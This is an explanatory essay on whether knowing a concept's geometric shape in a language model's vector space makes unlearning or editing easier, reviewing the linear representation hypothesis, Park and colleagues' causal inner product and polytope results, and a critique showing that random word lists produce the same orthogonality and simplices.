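# Does knowing the geometric shape of a concept make it easier to change what a language model knows about it?

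## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It turns each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers, and transforms that vector through a series of layers. Many researchers hold that a general concept such as "animal" has a definite shape among these vectors. Some think of it as a direction, others as a region, a curve or a polytope (the convex hull of finitely many points, as a triangle is the hull of its three corners). Researchers in machine unlearning look for ways to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or a certain concept. Their reasons include privacy law, copyright and the need to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

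Ali Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's dissertation on machine unlearning (University of Illinois, December 2025) connects the two lines of work. Chapter 6, on future directions, raises the question of how general concepts take geometric form in a language model's vector spaces. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny writes that an answer "will lead to easier manipulation of the model's knowledge about each concept". Testing this claim requires knowing what the vectors are, what it means for a concept to have a shape among them, and which manipulation should become easier and in what respect.

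### From text to vectors

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called the token's activation. Activations depend on context, so "bank" has one activation after "river" and another after "savings". The model predicts the next token from the activation at the last layer and last position, written λ(x), where x is the text so far.

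The model also stores one fixed vector for every token y in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector γ(y), which is part of its weights and stays the same whatever the text. The dot product λ(x)·γ(y) is the token's score, or logit. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the step from scores to probabilities as the softmax rule:

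P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

A language model converts logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the probabilities sum to one. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Geometry enters as soon as one compares two tokens. In the ratio of their probabilities the total cancels, and what remains is

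log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

So the model's odds of "queen" over "king" depend only on how far the final activation λ(x) extends along one direction, the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. It follows that adding a vector along this direction to λ(x) raises those odds. The formula does not establish that the same direction separates "woman" from "man" or "actress" from "actor", which has to be tested empirically.

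The formula also describes only the last step of the computation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the theory built on it covers only the last layer, although experimenters keep finding the clearest linear structure, and the most effective interventions, in the middle layers. They list this mismatch as an open problem. It complicates the dissertation's claim, because the best-proved geometry is not in the layers where intervening looks most promising.

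### The linear representation hypothesis

The informal idea is that a model encodes concepts as directions or linear subspaces of its vector space. The best-known example comes from 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues studied recurrent networks, an older type of language model. They found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". If that holds generally, adding a single male-to-female vector to the vector for any masculine word roughly gives the vector for its feminine counterpart.

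Early on, there was doubt about how generally this holds. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy tests of this kind but below 30% on a larger and more varied set. The idea still spread, and by December 2025 they could count 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from that year.

The idea that a model represents a concept as a direction is appealing partly because it seems to imply several things at once. Park and colleagues separate three claims. The first is that the differences between paired words (king and queen, man and woman) all lie along a common line. The second is that a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to activations, can measure the concept. The third is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. They proved that the three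 are equivalent under certain assumptions, then looked for evidence in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of 27 concepts, the word pairs lined up with a common direction far better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

Park and colleagues also tested the arithmetic on a sentence. After "Long live the", LLaMA-2's most likely next token was "king". They then added increasing multiples of the male-to-female vector to the final activation. At a multiple of 0.1, "Queen" was already the most likely token, and at 0.3, "king" had dropped out of the top five. In a related test, the same vector raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king", so it changed gender without changing capitalisation.

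This is real evidence that a known direction can give control over an output, but they concluded only that the hypothesis, if true, "may open up simple methods for interpretation and control of LLMs". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the account to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and represented categories as polytopes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's dissertation cites that extension directly before making its stronger claim, which uses "will lead" instead of "may".

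The linear representation hypothesis is hard to rely on as a whole. Its strong form, that every feature is a direction, has known counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week on a circle. Its weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee and colleagues want researchers who make such claims to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset, and to state whether the concept can only be read from the activations or whether the model also uses it to produce its output. Manipulation depends on whether the model uses the concept, because a probe may find a concept in a place where changing it has no effect.

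### What the dissertation proposes

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny divides the future work into three tasks. Task A starts from a forget set, the examples whose influence an unlearning method should remove, and seeks a smaller core set that would do the same job. For each example, the plan is to find the activations that matter causally by switching them on and off and watching the output. Each example is then scored on two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that switching the activation off makes the model lose an answer it was giving. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that switching the activation on makes the model gain an answer it was not giving. A greedy algorithm picks examples, within a size limit, to maximise a coverage score with diminishing returns. In such problems, greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible score, but this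 guarantee does not establish that a high score makes a model forget.

Task B moves from a set of examples to a concept. Its example in the dissertation is Harry Potter, with passages from the books as the seed. The dissertation assumes that the concept fills a finite region of the model's embedding space, and the goal is to find a minimal collection of example sets that together cover the region. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny would prompt the model to generate new passages, keep those that are fluent and close to the seed, and run the core-set method on the result. The closeness filter is in tension with the goal of covering the region, because it discards examples in the region that are far from the seed.

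Task C, the geometric one, is to characterise the structure of the concept and find how it differs from related concepts that the model should keep. The claim here is milder, that a better understanding "could lead to a more effective removal of knowledge". The tools under consideration make one change to a layer orthogonal to another so that the two interfere less.

The tasks are in an odd order, because Task B needs a region to cover but the region's shape is not examined until Task C. There is also a gap between the theory and the Harry Potter example. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method behind the polytope result handles only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it cannot place Babe Ruth among baseball players. The same limit applies to Harry Potter, whose name is two words.

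Above all, the chapter contains no argument that knowing a concept's geometry makes it easier to change what a model knows about it, and no experiment that tests this. The closest experiment is in chapter 5, on image classifiers. A classifier that has never seen an automobile tends to label one a truck. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's method predicts such errors from the angles between the classes' weight vectors, which are the counterparts of unembedding vectors in a language model. On a test for this pattern with automobiles, models retrained without the class scored 89.6%, the new method 82.1% and the best of ten competing methods 75.7%. Geometry may well have helped there, but an angle between two image classes is much simpler than the shape of a general concept in a language model, so the result doesn't automatically apply to language models.

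### Three things "manipulation" can mean

Manipulating what a model knows about a concept can mean steering the model, erasing the concept from its activations, or changing its weights. Steering changes activations while the model runs, to move its output towards or away from a concept. The "Long live the" experiment is an example. Concept erasure also changes activations, but it aims to make the concept impossible to read from them. Neither method changes the weights, so anyone who has the model can run it without the intervention, with all its knowledge intact.

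Changing a model's weights alters the stored model itself. Researchers call this knowledge editing or unlearning, depending on the goal. Knowledge editing aims to make the model answer differently about a chosen fact or concept, while unlearning aims to make it behave as if its training had never included that fact or concept. The literature uses these terms loosely. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues) edits directions in the parameters, and *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) applies small, low-rank updates to the weights. Both papers call this erasing, but their methods belong with editing and unlearning because they change the weights.

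In a dissertation on unlearning, "the model's knowledge" most naturally means the weights, though the dissertation's review of earlier work covers both steering methods and weight edits. Successful steering is therefore relevant to the claim but cannot settle it.

### Four things "easier" can mean

A fair test of "easier" compares a manipulation that uses the concept's shape with the same manipulation done without the shape, or with a random shape of the same size. Evidence that the shape helps has to show at least one of four kinds of improvement.

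Most obviously, the manipulation is easier if it needs fewer examples. Task A aims for this, and later work has addressed much the same problem, including *GRACE* (2026), which covers selecting core sets for unlearning in language models. *Less is More* reduces the data requirement in a different way, by working on a model's internal states as it processes a prompt, whereas most existing methods need the original training corpus. Knowing a concept's shape would help if a few examples were enough to determine it.

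A manipulation is also easier if it has fewer off-target effects, meaning that it changes less of the model's other behaviour. In *Break the Output Geometry for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Kim, Shen and colleagues trace part of the difficulty of avoiding these effects to the softmax arithmetic above, in which all contexts that lead to the same token share an unembedding vector. Suppose a model should forget one fact whose answer is "Paris". Lowering the score of "Paris" also damages the model's predictions for every other sentence that should end in "Paris", and knowing the geometric cause does not by itself prevent this damage.

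Someone who removes "animal" using examples of dogs, cats and horses presumably wants to remove otters too, even though none were shown. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish two goals by whether removal extends beyond the given examples. Untraining removes only the influence of those examples, and the model may still get them right because it learned the same thing from similar ones. Unlearning should produce a model that matches one that never saw any instance of the concept. They add that a partial forget set does not uniquely specify the concept. Dogs, cats and horses are all animals, but they are also all mammals and all things people keep.

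A shape might fill that gap. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so a linear map that sends each corner to zero also sends every point between them to zero, including points that nobody listed. However, the map removes the whole subspace that the corners span, including any components that other concepts have in it. And if the corners are the vectors of the concept's own members, as in the polytope result, one has to know those members before one can draw the shape. If the corners are dogs, cats and horses, the map is not guaranteed to remove an otter that lies outside their hull, unless the otter's vector is in their span.

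Finally, measuring a concept's shape before changing the model might make it possible to predict how well the change will work, or what it will damage. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) pursues a measure of difficulty based on circuits, the internal pathways that carry a computation, so one can try to predict difficulty without using concept shapes. A prediction based on shape would have to be more accurate than predictions based on circuits or on simpler measures, such as how often the concept occurs in the training data. It would also have to be recorded before the change, because with enough candidate shapes, one of them will fit almost any outcome afterwards.

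## Computing a concept's vector and polytope

The polytope account is a natural place to start testing the dissertation's claim because it includes a procedure for computing the shape. In their 2025 paper, Park and colleagues use only a model's unembedding vectors and lists of the words that belong to each concept, so they don't need to run the model on any text. They first whiten the unembedding vectors, changing coordinates so that the vectors have mean zero and equal spread in every direction. They then estimate one vector for each concept from the tokens on its list, and take the convex hull of several concepts' vectors as the polytope.

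### Why ordinary angles are not meaningful

Much of the account is about right angles, but training a language model does not fix the angles between its unembedding vectors. The softmax probabilities depend only on the dot products λ(x)·γ(y). Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A leaves these dot products, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged. Adding one constant vector to every unembedding vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the logits for a given text by the same amount.

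A two-dimensional example shows how this can change an angle. If the difference between "queen" and "king" is (1, 0) and the difference between "roi" and "king" is (0, 1), gender and language are at a right angle. An activation of (2, 3) then gives log-odds of 2 for "queen" over "king" and 3 for "roi" over "king". Suppose a matrix leaves (1, 0) unchanged and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1). The matching change moves the activation to (2, 1). The log-odds are still 2 and 3, but the angle between gender and language is now 45 degrees. Two models could therefore make identical predictions on every text but have different angles between the same concepts, so an angle measured with the ordinary dot product need not reflect anything about meaning.

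### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number and determines lengths and angles. The most familiar example is the Euclidean dot product. To choose a more suitable one, Park and colleagues (2024) added a requirement about meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Gender and language are causally separable because every combination has a word, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not, because a word cannot undergo both. A causal inner product is any inner product under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

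Such an inner product also connects the vector that measures a concept in an activation with the vector that is added to the activation to steer it. For gender, the measuring vector is a difference of unembedding vectors, such as the difference between "queen" and "king". Park and colleagues proved that a causal inner product converts the measuring vector into the steering vector if there are enough causally separable concepts to span the space. To get the vector for the "Long live the" experiment, they averaged the differences of 11 word pairs such as "actor" and "actress" and converted the result, so they did not have to find pairs of sentences that differ only in gender.

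Finding a causal inner product directly would take the directions of a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this with an assumption about words drawn at random from the vocabulary: learning that such a word is French tells one little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If causally separable concepts are uncorrelated in this sense, one can use the formula

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

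where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted once.

In a space of d dimensions, the orthogonality requirement imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions on a matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so d numbers in the formula remain to be chosen. Park and colleagues write that they have no principle for choosing them and take the simplest option. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions, they therefore choose 2,048 numbers for convenience. Causally separable concepts are orthogonal under every permitted choice, but the angle between two other concepts can depend on the choice.

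The evidence that this inner product works better than the Euclidean one is stronger for Gemma-2B than for LLaMA-2. In LLaMA-2, most pairs among the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues examined were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as two verb forms or two languages. To their surprise, the Euclidean product also did fairly well there, though it had clear failures, such as a large overlap between a word's rarity and many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean product did not capture the relations between concepts at all, while the causal inner product still did.

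### From a word list to a concept vector

Whitening builds the causal inner product into the coordinates. With μ as the mean unembedding vector, each token gets the new vector

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ)

and each activation becomes ℓ(x) = Σ^(1/2) λ(x). If the unembedding vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, whitening divides the coordinates by 10 and 1 respectively. The ordinary dot product of two whitened differences is then equal to their causal inner product, so all the usual geometry applies. The model's probabilities do not change, because the activations undergo the opposite transformation.

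Park and colleagues built their word lists from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Each entry is a set of synonyms, and the entry for "mammal" sits below the one for "animal". A concept's list contains every word in its own entry and in all the entries below it, so "dog" is in the lists for both "mammal" and "animal". They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and used only tokens that begin with a space, which marks the start of a word. They then kept the concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. This left 957 concepts, of which 593 were nouns and 364 were verbs.

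The simplest estimate of a concept's vector would be the mean of its whitened token vectors. Park and colleagues found that individual words scatter widely when projected on the mean, so they use a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates groups. The method favours directions in which the members of a group are close together and far from everything else. Let m be the mean of the concept's whitened token vectors, C their covariance matrix and C⁺ its pseudo-inverse, which acts as an inverse even when C does not have one. The estimate is

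u = C⁺m / ‖C⁺m‖

v = (u·m) u

Here u is a unit vector, and the concept vector v points along u with length equal to the members' average projection on u. Suppose the members have mean (1, 1) and variances of 1 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. Multiplying the mean by the inverse covariance gives (1, 4), which has the same direction as u, and the concept vector is about (0.29, 1.18). It lies mostly along the second axis, where the members vary less.

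A concept with 50 words has too little data to estimate the covariance of 2,048 coordinates. The sample covariance would have zero variance in at least 1,999 directions. Park and colleagues therefore use the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which shrinks the sample covariance towards a matrix with equal variance in every direction.

### From concept vectors to a polytope

The polytope represents a choice between categories, such as {mammal, bird, fish}. It is the convex hull of the categories' concept vectors, which are its corners, so three categories give a triangle and four can give a tetrahedron. The vectors of individual words such as "dog" and "cat" help determine where the mammal corner lies, but neither word has its own corner unless someone treats it as a separate category.

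Under this definition, even an arbitrary set such as {dog, sandwich, running} has a polytope. Park and colleagues prove that if the categories in a set are mutually exclusive and the model can produce every probability distribution over them, the polytope must be a simplex, which means that no corner lies in the flat through the others. For example, if the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, no movement along it could make fish more likely without also changing the odds of mammal against bird. When the vectors form a triangle, one can move towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side without changing those odds.

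### What gives a concept vector its length

Earlier work treated a concept as a direction with no set length, because adding a suitable vector once or twice changes the same concept. The vectors for a polytope also need lengths, because its corners must be at definite positions. Park and colleagues get the length from a stricter definition of what a concept's direction must do.

They call a concept subordinate to "is an animal" if it is a choice among animals, such as dog against cat or mammal against bird. Their definition requires that adding any positive multiple of the animal direction to an activation make an animal word more likely, without changing the probabilities of any concept subordinate to "is an animal" or causally separable from it.

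Suppose that an exact direction u of this kind exists. Adding it may not alter the odds of "dog" against "cat", so both tokens must have the same dot product with u. The same reasoning applies to any two animals. It also applies to any two words that are not animals, such as "rose" and "table". Between an animal and a non-animal there has to be a positive gap, b, or adding u would not make animals more likely. One can then place the origin so that the non-animals are at zero, which gives the theorem on length:

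- u·g(y) = b for every token y that names an animal
- u·g(y) = 0 for every other token

The concept vector is v(animal) = b·u, with length b. In an exact representation, every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", has a projection of exactly b onto u, and every other word has a projection of 0. Park and colleagues expect the projections in a trained model to scatter around these values, with a spread that is small compared with b. The vocabulary mean, which whitening moves to zero, also only approximates the origin in the theorem.

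### The four orthogonality relations

A second theorem applies when such vectors exist for concepts at several levels of a hierarchy. It gives four relations, where ⊥ means "is orthogonal to":

- v(animal) ⊥ v(mammal) − v(animal). Making animals more likely does not favour mammals over other animals.
- v(animal) ⊥ v(mammal) − v(bird). Making animals more likely does not favour mammals over birds.
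- v(animal) − v(plant) ⊥ v(mammal) − v(bird). Moving from plants to animals does not favour mammals over birds.
- v(mammal) − v(animal) ⊥ v(dog) − v(mammal). The step from animal to mammal is at a right angle to the step from mammal to dog.

The relation between animal and mammal is proved by contradiction. If the two vectors were not orthogonal, adding v(animal) would change the odds of mammals relative to other animals, which by definition it cannot do. The relation between animal and the mammal–bird difference follows by subtraction, and the remaining two relations follow from these by similar algebra.

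The mammal vector equals the animal vector plus a part at a right angle to it, so the mammal and animal vectors are not orthogonal. The bird vector also contains the animal vector, so mammal and bird should point in fairly similar directions. By the Pythagorean theorem, a more specific concept has a longer vector than the general one above it.

### A worked example with six tokens

This example uses a model with only six tokens: dog, robin, trout, rose, oak and moss. Their vectors are orthonormal, meaning each has length one and is at a right angle to the other five. This is a simplification, because whitened vectors also have mean zero, but subtracting the mean from all six would not change any of the odds or probabilities below.

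Let the animal vector be the mean of the animals:

v(animal) = (dog + robin + trout) / 3

Its dot product with each animal is 1/3 and with each plant 0, as the theorem on length requires. Its squared length is also 1/3. Therefore

v(animal)·(dog − v(animal)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

and the animal vector is orthogonal to the step from animal to dog. If each animal counts as a category of its own, the polytope is a triangle with corners at dog, robin and trout. The animal vector runs from the origin to the centre of this triangle and meets it at a right angle.

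Adding 3 times the animal vector to an activation that gives all six tokens the same probability raises every animal's logit by 3 × 1/3 = 1 and leaves the plants' logits unchanged. This multiplies the odds of each animal against each plant by e, about 2.72. The odds of one animal against another stay the same, because both logits rise by the same amount.

Now go back to the uniform start and add robin − dog instead. The logit of "robin" rises by 1, the logit of "dog" falls by 1, and the other four do not change. The added vector is orthogonal to the animal vector, since 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The total probability of an animal is

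(e + 1/e + 1) / (e + 1/e + 1 + 3) ≈ 4.09 / 7.09 ≈ 0.58

which is higher than the 0.50 at the start.

| | dog | robin | trout | each plant | all animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform start | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| After adding 3 × v(animal) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| After adding robin − dog | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

The total rises because softmax takes the exponential of each logit, and raising the logit of "robin" by 1 increases its exponential by more than lowering the logit of "dog" by 1 decreases its own. Adding a vector orthogonal to the animal vector keeps the average logit of the three animals fixed, but the probability of "animal" depends on the sum of their exponentials. Adding dog − robin would raise the total by just as much. Adding 2 × (robin − dog) raises it to 0.74, slightly more than adding 3 times the animal vector does.

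This is consistent with the definition that Park and colleagues use, which requires that adding the vector of a broad concept leave the choice among its members unchanged. In their proof, this choice is a conditional probability, here the chance of "dog" given that the next token is either "dog" or "robin". It stays at one half after 3 × v(animal) is added, even though the overall probability of "dog" rises from 0.17 to 0.24. The definition does not require the reverse, that adding robin − dog leave the total probability of "animal" unchanged. Animal is not subordinate to the choice between dog and robin, because it is the broader concept, and it is not causally separable from that choice, because no token is both a dog and not an animal.

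Orthogonality between two vectors is symmetrical, but it protects against off-target effects only when someone steers the broad concept, not the narrow one. Someone who steered a model to say "robin" instead of "dog", relying on the right angle to keep everything else the same, would also make the model talk about animals more often. This asymmetry matters for control. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) develops a steering method that takes the softmax rule into account.

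### The experiments on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3

To test whether concept vectors exist, Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from a random 70% of its words and held out the other 30%. They scored each held-out word by taking the dot product of its unembedding vector with the concept vector and dividing by the concept vector's squared length. A member of the concept should score 1 and any other word 0. For most noun concepts, the held-out words averaged close to 1, while random words averaged close to 0. As a control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might get the vector for "Tuesday". The held-out words then scored close to 0.

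Only the score of the held-out words is strong evidence. The words used for the estimate average exactly 1 because of how the formula sets the vector's length, and random words average about 0 on any vector because whitening gives the vocabulary a mean of zero. The held-out result gives some support to the possibility, raised in the dissertation, that some members of a concept are enough to find the rest. If a vector estimated from dogs, cats and horses also gives otters a high score, it has captured something the examples share. But the test may be easier than it looks, because the lists contain several forms of each word, and a random split can put "dogs" among the words used for the estimate and "dog" among those held out. Holding out all forms of a word together would be a harder test.

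Next, Park and colleagues tested the effect of adding a vector in Gemma-2B, using three pairs of contrasts, each with a parent and a child. For each pair, they added the parent's vector, scaled to length one, and computed the change in log-odds for every pair of tokens on opposite sides of each contrast. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the token pairs.

| Vector added | Change in this contrast | Child contrast | Change in the child contrast |
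|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, adding the vector changes the intended contrast a great deal and the child contrast hardly at all. A rise of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. But the definition requires the odds to stay the same for every pair of a mammal and a reptile, and an average near zero can result from large changes in opposite directions. The standard deviation is 1.22, so for a pair one standard deviation from the mean, the odds are multiplied or divided by more than 3. Adding the vector therefore favours some mammals over some reptiles, even though it doesn't favour mammals as a group.

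The numbers in the table are also weaker evidence about the model's behaviour than the word "intervention" suggests. The change in log-odds at the output layer is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two token vectors, so it is the same for every text and can be computed without running the model. Park and colleagues also estimated the added vectors from the full word lists, so the table includes no held-out words.

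To check the hierarchy, they compared the concept vectors with WordNet. Concepts that are close in WordNet had similar vectors, including siblings such as mammal and bird. After shuffling, the similarity between siblings disappeared, but parent and child vectors still resembled each other because the words on the child's list are also on the parent's.

Park and colleagues then tested for right angles by computing the cosine between each parent vector and the step from parent to child. A cosine of 0 is a right angle, and the values were close to 0 across the noun hierarchy. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, so this result needs a comparison. When they replaced the parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosine was far from 0. That comparison is weak because subtracting an unrelated vector from the child's vector guarantees a negative cosine between the unrelated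 vector and the difference. If the two original vectors have equal length, that cosine is about −0.71.

Shuffling the unembedding vectors gives a more informative comparison. With complete word lists, the right angles remained after shuffling, so they could not be evidence of meaning. They arose because each parent's list contains its child's. The same happens in the six-token example, where the mean of dog, rose and moss is orthogonal to the step from that mean to dog, even though the three words have no category in common. Park and colleagues therefore drew a separate 70% sample for every concept, so that the parent's sample no longer contained the child's. The cosines for the real vectors stayed close to 0, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2. Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles do reflect meaning, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language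 Models* disputes this, arguing that random concepts give the same result.

The right angles also depended on the choice of inner product. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors but did not whiten them, the right angles disappeared. With whitening, they found similar results for the verb hierarchy in Gemma-2B and for the noun hierarchy in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B.

There is less evidence for the polytopes than for the vectors. WordNet's animal categories, such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", are awkward to illustrate, so Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 for lists of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects to use in their pictures, and checked the lists by hand. The pictures show tokens clustering near the corners of a triangle and of a tetrahedron, as the theory predicts. But the researchers computed the vectors that define the plotted space from the same tokens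 they plotted. Their tests over hundreds of concepts cover vectors and right angles, but don't measure how well a polytope fits compared with another shape.

### Single tokens and the output layer

The restriction to single tokens, which rules out Harry Potter, also removes ordinary words from a concept's list. Park and colleagues could not use "princess", for example, because LLaMA-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess". Another problem is that one token can have several uses but only one unembedding vector. The token "est" is a French word, and LLaMA-2 also uses it to build "estuary" and "estrange". Similarly, "seal" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the seal on a letter.

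The list also determines what kind of concept the vector can represent. The animal vector represents whether the next word names an animal. A model that completes "Whales breathe" with "air" is using knowledge about an animal, but "air" is not on the animal list, and no step in the procedure detects such knowledge. The vector therefore represents a property of the output, which is narrower than what the dissertation means by a model's knowledge about a concept.

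The theory is limited to the last layer because of the whitening, which Park and colleagues say works only there. The model takes the dot product of the final activation with each unembedding vector, which ties their coordinates together. An activation in a middle layer still has to pass through more nonlinear layers, so the covariance of the unembedding vectors does not give the right inner product for it.

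## Checking the polytope against random concepts

If a polytope reflects what a concept means, a list of unrelated words should not produce one. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique from the blog track of the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, tests this using the code that Park and colleagues released. The critics ran the code with its original settings on emotion words, sorted under headings such as joy and sadness, and on five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. They also ran it on the original animal categories after replacing Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one.

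The plots showed right angles in all three cases, and simplices for both the nonsense categories and the untrained matrix. An untrained matrix contains no information about animals, so a pattern that appears there cannot be evidence of meaning. The critics conclude that the orthogonality and polytope results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", which is right about the plots but too strong for the concept vectors themselves.

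### Right angles by default

Two random directions in a plane can form any angle, but in a space with thousands of dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular. Their dot product is a sum of thousands of small terms that are as likely to be negative as positive, so the terms mostly cancel. For random unit vectors in d dimensions, the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.022, so around 95% of random pairs form an angle between 87.5 and 92.5 degrees. The 957 WordNet concepts make about 457,000 pairs. If all their vectors were random, even the largest cosine would be about 0.11.

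Whitening gives token vectors much the same property, whether the matrix is trained, shuffled or untrained. Because whitened vectors have identity covariance, their average squared length is 2,048 and the typical size of the dot product between two of them is √2048, about 45, so the ratio is again 0.022. The critics point out that whitening could make all the tokens exactly orthogonal if a vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions. Gemma has about 125 tokens for every dimension, so its tokens can only be approximately orthogonal.

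Token vectors in trained models are nearly orthogonal even without whitening. According to *Representational Capacity* (2026), the cosines between token embeddings in many trained models stay tightly centred near zero, much as they were at random initialisation. But they lean slightly towards positive values, with a longer tail on that side, which comes from tokens with related meanings.

Vectors can therefore be nearly orthogonal across a whole vocabulary even if some groups of them have real structure. Gemma's tokens make about 33 billion pairs, while a list of a hundred mammals makes fewer than 5,000, so the mammal vectors could be strongly alike without visibly changing the average over all pairs.

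### A hierarchy of nonsense

The six-token example shows how little the hierarchy relations require. Its tokens are dog, robin, trout, rose, oak and moss, and their vectors are orthogonal and have length one. Suppose someone calls dog, rose and moss "bleggs", calls the other three "rubes", and decides that dog and rose are a special kind of blegg called a "lant". (The critique uses the same made-up words for letters of the alphabet.) If each category's vector is the mean of its members,

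v(blegg) = (dog + rose + moss) / 3

v(lant) = (dog + rose) / 2

All four relations hold:

- v(blegg)·(v(lant) − v(blegg)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- v(blegg)·(dog − moss) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (v(blegg) − v(rube))·(dog − moss) = 0 − 0 = 0
- (v(lant) − v(blegg))·(dog − v(lant)) = (1/2 − 1/2) − (1/3 − 1/3) = 0

The mean of N orthonormal vectors has a dot product of 1/N with each of those vectors, and therefore with the mean of any subset of them. Its squared length is also 1/N. The relations therefore hold for any nested lists, whether or not the lists make sense.

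The critique mistakenly writes each category vector here as the sum of its members instead of their mean. The first relation then gives 1 − 3 = −2 instead of the 0 that a right angle requires. The sum of three tokens points in the same direction as their mean but is three times as long, and this relation depends on length. Using means gives 0, so the argument still holds.

### Why any list gives a simplex

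Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, which random points practically never do. More generally, k points in general position form a simplex if k is at most the number of dimensions plus one. A simplex in Gemma's space can therefore have up to 2,049 categories as its vertices, and the published plots use three or four.

A further random point almost never falls inside such a simplex, for the same reason that a random point in a room almost never lies exactly on a given sheet of paper. Adding categories hardly helps. The critics cite a theorem that implies it would take on the order of 2^1024/2048 categories, a number with over 300 digits, to give a random vector a reasonable chance of falling inside their hull.

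Park and colleagues proved that a natural set of categories must form a simplex. In 2,048 dimensions, almost any set of concepts does, including {dog, sandwich, running}. The positions of the corners could help someone change a model, but these are just the concept vectors. Once someone has those vectors, knowing that they form a simplex adds almost nothing.

In the plots, the tokens of each category cluster near its corner, but the tokens of a nonsense category would also form a cluster. Suppose someone draws 100 tokens at random and averages their whitened vectors. The vectors mostly cancel, leaving an average with a length of about √(2048/100), or 4.5. The 100 tokens then have a mean projection of 4.5 onto the direction of their average, while the rest of the vocabulary has a mean projection of about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. On a plot with this direction as an axis, the random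 tokens stand well apart from the rest because their average defines the axis. When one reader repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary, simplices appeared again, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories, as one would expect if the animal words also have something in common.

The same arithmetic affects the results on adding vectors. For two random lists of 100 tokens each, adding a vector of length one that points from the first list's average to the second's raises the log-odds of a token on the second list against one on the first. The average rise is about 6.4, compared with the 5.13 that Park and colleagues found for plants and animals. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the lists differ in length and Park and colleagues' estimator is more elaborate than a mean. Still, meaningless lists could produce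 a rise of this size, so a large effect on the words used to estimate a vector is weak evidence that the vector represents a concept.

### What the critique does not remove

Park, the polytope paper's first author, replied to an early version of the critique. He agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the team responded by adding the tests with shuffled vectors and separate samples.

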